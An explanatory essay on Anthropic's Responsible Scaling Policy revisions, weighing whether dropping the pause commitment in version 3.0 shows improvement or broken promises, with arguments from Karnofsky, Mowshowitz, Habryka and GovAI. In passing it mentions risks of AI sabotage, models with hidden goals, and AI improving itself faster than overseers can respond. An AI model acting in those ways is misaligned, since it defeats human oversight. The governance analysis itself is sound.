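# How AI safety critics read the revisions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

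## What the policy is, and how a revision can be evidence of trustworthiness

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, will handle models that could help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic issued the first version on 19 September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy and that eleven others had followed by early 2026. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on these policies in their own rules.

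People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI disagree about what the revisions show. Some see a company improving a first draft as it gains experience. Others see a company withdrawing promises as they came due, and some doubt that the promises ever constrained it. The disagreement sharpened after Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. Many outsiders who follow the company closely concluded that it had broken its commitments, according to the essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some now give no weight to any AI company's safety commitments.

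Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Its purpose, according to the certificate of incorporation quoted by Willison (2026), is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". The company has its offices in San Francisco and is led by two of its co-founders, Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president. Both are named in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its October 2026 application to sell shares to the public.

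Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains why a company that fears AI would build it. He argues that a leading developer that works carefully can get its rivals to adopt the same practices, because recruits, customers and the press reward them. He calls this a "Race to the Top". The RSP was part of that plan, since Anthropic hoped other companies would copy it. The plan depends on outsiders believing that the careful practices are real, so a loss of trust harms Anthropic more than it would harm a company without such a plan.

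### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

The policy covers only the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic's staff test a model for specific dangerous abilities and compare the results with a capability threshold, a written description of the level of ability that calls for stronger protection. If the model has reached the threshold, or if the staff cannot show that it is still safely below it, the company applies the safeguards of the matching AI Safety Level (ASL).

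Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines an ASL as a set of technical and operational measures. The deployment measures aim to stop users from misusing the model, and the security measures aim to stop thieves from copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The weights need protecting because anyone who has them can run the model without the deployment safeguards. ASL-2, the baseline, includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests and guarding its weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 has to withstand more capable attackers, such as sophisticated criminal groups, though not the strongest states.

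One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The wording has not changed since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The word "significantly" is important because a chatbot that gives the chemical formula of sarin adds nothing to what a library offers. The concern is a model that guides a novice through a long series of steps the novice could not otherwise complete.

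The procedure had its first real use in May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had concluded that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3. It had not yet determined whether Opus 4 did, but applied the ASL-3 safeguards anyway. For deployment, it added classifiers, which are separate AI models that monitor prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. It also paid outside researchers to look for ways around them. For security, it put in place more than 100 controls. One requires two people to authorise access to the model's weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because the weights make a very large file, this limit slows down a thief copying them and makes the theft easier to catch.

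This rule favours protection when there is doubt. But Anthropic designs the tests, runs them and decides whether doubt remains, and that decision has become harder as the models have improved. In February 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a separate threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

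Version 3.0 changed what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Earlier versions required Anthropic to put specific safeguards in place as its models reached higher levels of ability, and the company committed to stop scaling or delay deployment if it fell behind (the pause commitment). The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For the weapons threshold above, Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones. It recommends a more demanding standard for the industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic expects to meet that standard too, but does not guarantee it.

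The policy now uses the ASL labels only to name safeguards already in use. For future abilities, it calls for a safety argument instead of listing the controls in advance. It also introduces a Risk Report, due every three to six months, in which Anthropic publicly assesses the danger from its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated safety goals that the company does not treat as binding.

### Who can change the policy, and who can enforce it

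The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board of directors approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created to keep the company to its mission. The Trust cannot veto changes. Anthropic must publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. A change can therefore take effect on the day the public first sees it.

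The two officers who propose amendments also decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model, and the Responsible Scaling Officer rules on what the policy means in doubtful cases. The one exception is that the board and the Trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose the same danger.

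The Trust's strength as a check is disputed. Since version 3.2 of the policy, it can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewer. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the share filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust until enough founders have left.

No outsider enforces the RSP. Anthropic calls it a voluntary framework and covers its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. The RSP does provide for a third party to check compliance about once a year, but the check covers only procedure. For example, a reviewer can confirm that a Risk Report came out on time without assessing whether its conclusions were sound.

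In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation group METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models covered in that section of the August 2026 report was low. But METR also judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so. Such a review can embarrass the company and inform the public, but the RSP gives the reviewer no power to hold back a model. Williams and Freund therefore complain that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

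### The versions so far

Anthropic lists nine versions, and 3.4 was still the current one in mid-November 2026.

| Version | In effect from | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Introduces capability thresholds as a separate idea from ASLs; makes testing rules and safeguards less prescriptive |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a weapons threshold for help to state programmes; splits the AI research threshold in two |
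| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes more kinds of insider from the ASL-3 Security Standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Rewrites the whole policy; drops the pause commitment; adds Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; states that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust powers over outside review |
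| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold again; lets Anthropic show fully unredacted Risk Reports to fewer staff |

Anthropic made three revisions in the policy's first twenty months, then issued five versions in less than five months of 2026. The version numbers are a poor guide to importance, because changing a few words in a footnote can matter more than adding pages of new procedure.

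### What it means to trust a company

People who call Anthropic trustworthy or untrustworthy may have any of three qualities in mind. The first is keeping its word, which means doing what it promised. The second is candour, which means saying openly what it has changed and where it has fallen short. The third is judgement, which means choosing well when no rule binds it. A company can have one of these qualities without the others, and a single revision can count against one and in favour of another.

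Version 2.0 shows how a revision can be evidence of trustworthiness. Along with it, Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy and admitted four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Staff had replaced the placeholder tasks in the autonomy tests without amending the policy, which was unclear about whether they had to. The tests in one area had not been designed to establish the safety margin the policy described. Anthropic thought none of this had created more than minimal risk.

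These admissions count slightly against the company's record of keeping its word. They count in favour of its candour, since outsiders had little chance of discovering a three-day delay inside the company. Its judgement is harder to assess. Version 2.0 extended the interval between tests from three months to six, and Anthropic said the shorter interval had produced rushed work. Readers who accept that explanation see a company learning how to test properly, but sceptics see it extending a deadline it had missed.

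People divided in the same way over version 3.0, with much more at stake. Williams and Freund report that some people lost confidence in all of Anthropic's commitments when it dropped the pause commitment. Their own view was rather negative at first but became more favourable, because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not have kept. Both sides could be right, since the critics were judging whether Anthropic keeps its word and Williams and Freund were giving it credit for candour. Whether dropping the commitment was wise is a separate question that depends on whether a pause by one company would make the world safer.

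Anthropic's judgement also shows in conduct that the policy does not cover. In November 2026, months after dropping the pause commitment, it held back the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

### How far a revision should move belief

Both trustworthy and untrustworthy companies revise their policies. A revision should lower trust only to the extent that an untrustworthy company is more likely to make it than a trustworthy one. If both are equally likely to make it, trust should stay the same, however unwelcome its content. If a trustworthy company is more likely to make it, trust should rise. This follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule of probability for updating a belief on new evidence.

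Suppose an observer thinks there is a 60% chance that a company is trustworthy, and expects a certain kind of revision 50% of the time from a trustworthy company and 80% of the time from an untrustworthy one. These figures are illustrative and do not estimate anything about Anthropic. Of 100 such companies, 60 would be trustworthy, and 30 of those would make the revision. Of the 40 untrustworthy companies, 32 would make it. So 30 of the 62 companies that make the revision would be trustworthy, and seeing the revision should lower the observer's estimate from 60% to about 48%.

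A revision lowers the estimated probability that a company is trustworthy by twelve percentage points, which is a real drop but well short of proof of bad faith. An observer who lowers the estimate when a company revises its policy must also raise it when a company does not. Of the 38 companies that leave their policy alone, 30 are trustworthy, so seeing no revision should raise the estimate to about 79%.

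A careful company that amends its policy once because the technology is moving fast will probably amend it again for the same reason. Anthropic's eight revisions are therefore not independent evidence, and their number alone is little guide to whether the company can be trusted. Applying the same discount for each revision, starting again from 60%, would wrongly reduce trust to about 3%.

The content and circumstances of a revision are better evidence of a company's trustworthiness than the fact that it revised its policy. An observer may think that trustworthy and untrustworthy companies would both clarify an ambiguous definition, but that an untrustworthy one is much more likely to relax a requirement just before it applies, as critics say Anthropic did in May 2025. Late changes are more common among honest companies than they may first appear, though, because a company often discovers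 what is wrong with a requirement only when it has to meet it. The observer therefore also has to consider how openly the company announced the change and what reasons it gave. Most of the disagreement over the RSP is about how likely trustworthy and untrustworthy companies are to make a given revision, and those likelihoods have to be judged separately for whether a company keeps its word, is candid and has good judgement.

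## The case that the revisions are improvements

Defenders of version 3.0 argue that a trustworthy company in Anthropic's position would have made the same changes, so the rewrite gives no reason to trust Anthropic less. The fullest statement of this argument is Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which he wrote in a personal capacity. Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its own policy and began pushing for a rewrite the next month. He then led the rewrite, and the resulting design is largely his.

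Karnofsky supports the change without the reluctance he thinks many of its other supporters feel. He is disappointed that governments show so little interest in strong AI regulation, but he thinks the old policy was doing harm as well as good and that the new one will reduce risk more. He also denies that a sudden rise in danger or a recent political setback prompted the rewrite. He describes the first version as a draft with design flaws, and says he would have pushed for something far less ambitious if he had known that people would see loosening it as dishonourable.

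### What Anthropic had hoped for

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic describes what it expected of the policy when it wrote the first version in 2023. Staff would build safeguards faster if a model could not launch without them. Other companies and lawmakers would follow Anthropic's example. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. By the time models needed protection that no company could provide alone, governments would be ready to help.

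Anthropic reports that its staff built the ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But the thresholds did little to create agreement about the danger, and the US federal government prioritized competitiveness and economic growth. These two problems weaken the case for a pause in particular. A company that pauses might lead others to stop if there is a clear sign of danger and governments are willing to act, but otherwise it may fall behind.

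### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky starts from the original idea's assumption that tests would at some point show a model to be dangerous, early enough to prevent serious harm but late enough for the evidence to convince other people. Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 was different. It applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

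Anthropic explains in its announcement why the evidence remains ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company cannot use those tests to argue that a model is safe. But a model that passes them may still be little help to someone trying to make a weapon in a laboratory. Laboratory trials provide better evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials finish. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone" and expects companies to remain in it for a long time.

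A rule that treats a model as dangerous until it is shown to be safe is practical as long as the company can build the safeguards the rule requires. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would no longer have been able to do so at the next levels. The old policy gave little detail about them, but people generally understood it to require protecting model weights against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have such protection ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or releasing models only in very limited settings. He cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that the highest level of security was not currently possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

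Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong and is one of Anthropic's sharpest critics, agrees that the requirement was unachievable. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he recalls repeatedly telling Anthropic employees that they could not secure the company against state hackers, and being told that he did not understand security well enough. He adds that the commitment misled others, including some who thought it vital to build powerful AI before China did and assumed that Anthropic could stop China from stealing it.

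Habryka's agreement supports changing the policy, but it also gives a reason to doubt Anthropic's judgement. Computer security is a mature field, and experts already knew how hard it is to keep out determined state-backed hackers. If Anthropic was overconfident about that, it may be even more overconfident about newer problems, such as telling whether a model has hidden goals.

Karnofsky also argues that the old policy put pressure on the people who assess the models. A finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down. That could have been extremely damaging to the company and, in his view, would have done the public little good. He says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but such pressure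 can bias judgement when the evidence is ambiguous. Version 3.0 makes it easier for staff to report that a model is dangerous.

Critics have used this candid admission against him. In the second part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz endorses the reply that a company that cannot trust its own measurements when a pause depends on them has shown that self-regulation does not work. Anthropic could also have dealt with the pressure by keeping the pause and giving the decision to outsiders. Karnofsky's reasons for moving slowly on outside review are practical. Reviewers would see highly sensitive information, few organisations have the experience, and many potential reviewers have social or financial ties to Anthropic's staff. These reasons explain why outside review could not start everywhere at once, but they do not show that removing the pause was the only remedy.

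Karnofsky then argues that one company's pause would achieve little. Anthropic makes the same argument in version 3.0, warning that if careful developers stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow AI development alone without regulation.

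Karnofsky accepts that a unilateral pause could do good in some circumstances by alarming the public and prompting governments to act, but he does not think it would in the political climate of early 2026. Anthropic would have no persuasive evidence to support its alarm, so he expects it would look deluded while its rivals found it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thinks a company asking everyone to slow down is more credible if it could win the race. He has written a private document on when a unilateral pause would be right, but does not think he can define those circumstances well enough in advance to commit Anthropic to pausing in them.

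The policy describes the race between AI companies as a collective action problem, which normally means that every company would prefer a general slowdown but none wants to slow down alone. Promises to be careful if others are careful can help with such a problem. Karnofsky disagrees with that description because he believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, promises between companies will not be enough, and only governments can slow the race.

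Finally, he thinks a public goal motivates people inside a company best when it is ambitious but achievable. He compares it to a five-kilometre race, which he runs faster when he aims for his personal record than when he aims for the world record. The work on ASL-3 gave many departments a shared target, which included protecting against users who try to get round the safeguards. The higher levels gave them little to work towards. Staff could either gamble on long shots that would probably waste effort, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

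Karnofsky also worries that the old targets drew attention to the wrong things. Anthropic worked hard to stop thieves from copying model weights, and he thinks it may have neglected routine security improvements that protect against many kinds of attack. More generally, he wants to reduce risk as much as possible for a given burden on the business. Burdensome rules that achieve little encourage staff to satisfy the wording instead of the purpose, and they can turn people against safety work altogether.

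Other employees defend the change with more regret. Drake Thomas, whom Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, felt something like grief for the clear thresholds of version 1.0, but he now thinks they distorted priorities and did little to reduce risk in the conditions of 2026. Sam Bowman says Anthropic misjudged how favourable the political environment would be. He thinks the new commitments still matter because outsiders can verify more of what the company does.

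Karnofsky saw from the inside how the old policy worked, and outsiders have no comparable evidence on the pressures he describes. His argument is persuasive against requirements that nobody could meet, but less so against binding commitments that Anthropic could meet. He replies that AI changes too quickly for anyone to be sure a commitment will still make sense when it applies, which is a reason to make few commitments but hardly a reason to make none.

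### How version 3.0 works

According to Karnofsky, the old list of thresholds and safeguards was meant to describe what would make AI safe worldwide, give Anthropic a framework for assessing risk in public, and set targets for its staff. Version 3.0 splits these purposes among recommendations for the whole industry, Risk Reports, and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, respectively.

The gap between the recommendations and Anthropic's own plans varies by threshold. Version 3.0 has three thresholds besides the one for known types of chemical and biological weapons.

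| Threshold | What Anthropic plans regardless of rivals | What a developer should be able to argue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons, with potential damage far beyond COVID-19 | ASL-3 protections or better across more uses; proposals to governments for early detection | Even well-resourced attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause such a catastrophe |
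| Sabotage by an AI system that has extensive access and can act on its own | An account of the system's abilities, the monitoring and the risk in Risk Reports | AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely |
| AI that can automate or greatly speed up research | Ambitious security projects, full records of critical development work, checks on the model's behaviour, and outside review | Users, thieves, insiders and the AI itself are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

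Anthropic expects to meet its recommendations on known weapons and sabotage. It makes no such prediction about novel weapons or automated research, where the danger could be greatest. For automated research, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk. Mowshowitz infers that it does not expect to meet the recommendations there. He also objects that the planned measures do little about the main danger of automated research, which is that AI could improve itself faster than people can respond.

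The policy says that ideally third parties, probably under national regulation, would decide whether each leading developer's safety arguments are strong enough. Mowshowitz points out that until they do, anyone who trusts Anthropic to judge its own arguments has to consider whether they would also trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to judge theirs.

A Risk Report covers every model available to the public, and any internal model that poses significant extra risk. In it, Anthropic must state whether it thinks a model has crossed a threshold, whether the safeguards meet the industry recommendation, and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic must also disclose missed Roadmap goals. Under version 3.0, outside review is required only if the report covers a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress and the public version omits information needed to judge the risk.

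If Anthropic believes that the whole industry poses a high risk but goes ahead partly because its rivals pose the same risk, its report must also compare its models' capabilities and safeguards with theirs, set out any benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The Roadmap covers security, alignment (making models behave as intended), safeguards against misuse, and policy. One goal in the first edition was to find weaknesses in Anthropic's systems more effectively than the hundreds of outside researchers it pays to look for them. Another was to use AI to search its development records for signs of misconduct by employees or AI systems. Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it cannot meet it. The published Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) leaves out some details to protect the company's intellectual property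 and avoid helping attackers, but Anthropic shares the full version with all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Karnofsky expects the Roadmap to motivate people through the threat of embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews. He concedes that this is a weaker threat than a halt to training, but hopes that more specific and realistic goals will make up for it. He says it is an open question whether they will.

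Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving AI that could greatly speed up research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then delay development and deployment until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, and it would delay until its own were at least as good. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic also promises a significant effort to match it, but would not necessarily delay a model to do so.

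Mowshowitz points out that these promises do not cover the situation he considers most likely, in which a close rival has weaker safeguards. In that case, they would not require Anthropic to delay. Karnofsky himself expects little from them, because companies know too little about each other's models and safeguards to promise more. He regards them mainly as a signal of Anthropic's intentions. Anthropic spelled out in version 3.1 that it is free to pause, but this does not oblige it to do so.

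### Why two outside researchers changed their minds

Williams and Freund, researchers at GovAI, at first reacted rather negatively. They worried that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought that a real pause would have been a credible warning, and that a report describing a high risk and then justifying going ahead would attract less attention.

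Some critics became more positive about the revisions after comparing Anthropic's options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which let it relax its safeguards because of a competitor, but this would have given it a reason to play down the risk its own models added. These critics preferred the third option, which was to drop the commitment, explain why, and introduce other measures. They also valued the reports on internal models, because those models can be dangerous before the public has access to them, and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection.

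Their conclusion depends partly on a prediction they already held, that Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they believed the change gave up little. A reader who thought a pause was fairly likely would see a larger loss, and could oppose the change while accepting everything else they say.

Williams and Freund still had several concerns. They think Anthropic could rely less on judging itself if it helped create independent reviewers by committing to work with them. They worry that other companies might now weaken their own commitments without adding Risk Reports or a Roadmap. They also argue that if only collective action can control the risk, Anthropic should press harder for regulation than it has. They suggest binding commitments that would place little burden on Anthropic, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain level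 of ability. These suggestions are a problem for Karnofsky's argument because they seem both useful and achievable.

Karnofsky is less worried about imitation. He does not believe that any leading company would pause for long because of a voluntary policy, so he thinks little is lost if companies admit this. He concedes that a company could copy version 3.0 and publish worthless reports. But readers could compare those reports with Anthropic's, and he hopes this would put pressure on the other company to improve its reports.

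Karnofsky argues that governments find it easier to require what companies already do, so achievable practices should become law sooner than ambitious promises. Mowshowitz thinks the same observation supports firm commitments, since a company that refuses to bind itself gives lawmakers less to build on. Karnofsky also hopes that regulators will take the rewrite as an admission that companies cannot keep the risk low by themselves, but he acknowledges that they might instead dismiss the industry recommendations as empty talk.

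### Danger that rises without an alarm

Chris Painter of METR welcomed the published risk assessments and safety goals, but he took the rewrite as a sign that safety methods were falling behind AI's abilities. Mowshowitz quotes his remarks to TIME in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Painter worries about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which, without a threshold that could temporarily halt development, the danger may increase slowly and never set off an alarm.

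Karnofsky's account of the grey zone partly answers this. Applying ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 did not alarm the world, so the old thresholds were a poor warning to outsiders. But they also forced Anthropic to add safeguards, argue that the model was still below the threshold, or stop. Under version 3.0, each Risk Report could describe slightly more danger than the last and still justify going ahead. Mowshowitz adds that a company with no commitment to pause may stop maintaining the ability to do so.

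The reports could still provide a warning if Anthropic writes them frankly, which would weaken Painter's objection. The policy requires the company to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk, even if rivals' models make its own contribution look small. Karnofsky thinks staff will be more honest now that such a finding no longer threatens to stop the company's work.

### Whether competition can excuse any risk

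Mowshowitz fears that the behaviour of other companies will become an excuse for going ahead however great the risk. Kaplan's defence in TIME is limited to situations in which others are going ahead and Anthropic is not adding to the overall risk. That limit is hard to apply to a leading developer, because its newest model may be the first with a dangerous ability and its progress may cause competitors to hurry. If several companies each assume that the others will continue, each can conclude that its own contribution is small, even though together they create a large risk.

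Karnofsky replies that version 3.0 does not say Anthropic will continue regardless of the danger. To rely heavily on competition as a justification, the company would have to explain its reasoning in a Risk Report that the board and the Trust approve, which makes it harder to use this argument quietly. Karnofsky also would not want Anthropic to go ahead with a high-risk system if an industry-wide pause or slowdown looked possible. But the policy sets no level of risk above which Anthropic must stop while a dangerous rival is close behind. Thomas, who supports version 3.0, acknowledges a reasonably strong moral case against imposing a material risk of human extinction, whatever competitors do.

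### Why Anthropic did not use the escape clause

Critics have asked why Anthropic did not leave the old policy in place until it needed the escape clause. In version 1.0, the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 broadened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

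Karnofsky does not think that waiting would have been obviously wrong, but he argues against it. Staff would have had conflicting priorities, because the old policy required whatever would make the risk low and the Roadmap required what they could realistically achieve. The pressure on risk assessments would have continued every day. He also doubts that using the clause would have alarmed anyone, and thinks other companies would have learned from it that they could abandon a safety commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

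The argument about timing is convincing. Anthropic announced the change before it needed the exception. That gave outsiders time to object, and it is better evidence of candour than a change just before a release would have been. Mowshowitz believes Anthropic broke its promises, but he also credits it for saying so in advance.

The other reasons do not explain why the new policy treats uncertainty about rivals differently. Under the old clause, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if a dangerous rival had reached a threshold or was about to. Under version 3.0, a lead requires Anthropic to delay only if it has clear evidence that no rival is close. Companies seldom know how advanced their rivals' unreleased models are, so Anthropic will often be unable to establish either. The new policy then lets it go ahead without the stronger safeguards that the old one would have kept in force.

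## The case that Anthropic broke promises

Many critics who accuse Anthropic of breaking its word also think the old policy had to be dropped. They object that Anthropic's staff told people the RSP bound the company, that people relied on this, and that the company then acted as if it had always been free to withdraw the promise. Their accusation does not depend on Anthropic having trained a model while the rules in force required a pause.

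Mowshowitz sets out the case at length in the first part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He draws on Habryka, on Ruben Bloom, who also works on LessWrong, and on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge. The LessWrong commenter aysja makes a similar case in reply to Karnofsky. Anthropic rejects the description, and Kaplan told TIME he did not think the company was making "any kind of U-turn".

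### The wording of the pause commitment

In version 1.0, Anthropic committed in bold type to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of new models if its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. One reader pointed out at the time that "and/or" might let the company delay a release while it kept training. Another passage closes that gap by committing Anthropic to pause training before a model became too capable for the security measures in place.

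Anthropic also said that if a test gave a warning before the next level's security measures were ready, its staff would pause training and investigate. If the warning proved right, they would not resume until Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed into the next level, they would lock down its weights, and senior managers would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It expected its main near-term commitments to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might start to matter within a year or two.

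At least one early statement was less firm. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that its safety levels "implicitly" required it to pause training temporarily.

Version 1.0 also allowed Anthropic to change all of this, and Anthropic warned in the opening paragraph that the framework would evolve. But it wrote that most updates would be "incremental", such as adding a safety level or adjusting the tests. The one substantial loosening it described was the escape clause for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as it could.

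In a footnote on ordinary competition, Anthropic said it would measure a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI systems, so a rival's dangerous model could not reduce the safeguards that Anthropic's own model needed. It wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and added that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

Version 2.0 softened the commitment in October 2024. In *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company described a "more flexible and nuanced approach" and said it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But the central instruction was no longer simply to pause. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Versions 2.1 and 2.2 kept this wording.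 Anthropic could comply without stopping if temporary measures reduced the risk enough. A halt remained possible, because the policy still had a section on restricting deployment and further scaling.

Version 2.0 also widened the escape clause, which no longer required the dangerous developer to resemble a rogue state or the catastrophe to be imminent. Anthropic would still have to make a case to the US government for regulation, but the clause that Mowshowitz quotes does not require it to consult governments before acting. The 2023 justification was that AI might help stop a catastrophe, whereas the 2024 justification was that Anthropic would add little to a danger someone else had created, which is close to the reasoning that the 2023 footnote had rejected.

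Version 3.0 removed the general commitment, leaving only the promises to delay in two narrow situations.

### Whether the right to amend is a defence

On the most literal reading, Anthropic promised only to follow whichever version of the policy was in force. On that reading, it could drop any requirement without breaking a promise, as long as it followed the amendment procedure.

In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, aysja writes that most readers expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the link between danger and pausing, which was the main reason many of them supported such policies. Karnofsky replies that a completely new kind of risk framework was always likely to change dramatically. He says other projects he has worked on became almost unrecognisable, and that he would never have agreed that only the details of this one would change.

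The text of version 1.0 supports aysja. Karnofsky may be accurately describing what he expected, but he did not work at Anthropic in 2023, and the company told readers that most changes would be incremental. This was a forecast, not a guarantee, so it does not settle whether Anthropic broke a promise, but it does show that the critics had a basis for their expectations.

The defence is stronger against people who relied on the policy later. By February 2026, version 1.0 had been out of force for sixteen months, and anyone who had read version 2.0 closely could see that Anthropic had given itself more flexibility. But the wider escape clause still set conditions, and Anthropic never had to meet them because it used the amendment procedure to drop the pause commitment.

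### What employees told people

The best-documented statement by an employee comes from 2023. A critic had complained online that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, for how long, or what would allow it to continue. Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that the critic was hard to take seriously and had evidently not read the policy, and wrote that he was disappointed by such "exceedingly lazy takes". He thought the policy's safeguards were not enough to prevent an existential catastrophe, but he called it "patently false" that the conditions were unclear. He pointed to the bold text on the second page and said the security requirements could cause a pause on their own.

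Habryka argued that the security requirements were a checklist Anthropic could complete whenever it liked, so he could not see how they would ever stop a company that wanted to continue. Hubinger granted that they were a fairly weak commitment to pause. But he said Anthropic had committed to pause in some circumstances, and he saw a reasonable chance that the security rules would lead to a pause. To test this, Habryka set up a prediction market, where people bet on whether an event will happen. According to Mowshowitz, the market probability was about zero by April 2026.

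After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said that people were misreading his old reply. He had been disputing the critic's claim that the text was unclear, not discussing whether Anthropic might change it. He added that he had always thought the value of such policies depended on governments turning them into law, and since that had become very unlikely, people should now expect less from them.

Habryka does not accept this. The critic had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause, and Habryka thinks a company has not committed to pausing if it can cancel the commitment at any time. He imagines a user asking a website's owner whether the site will pass on private messages. The owner indignantly points to a privacy policy that forbids this, then changes the policy a week later and passes the messages on.

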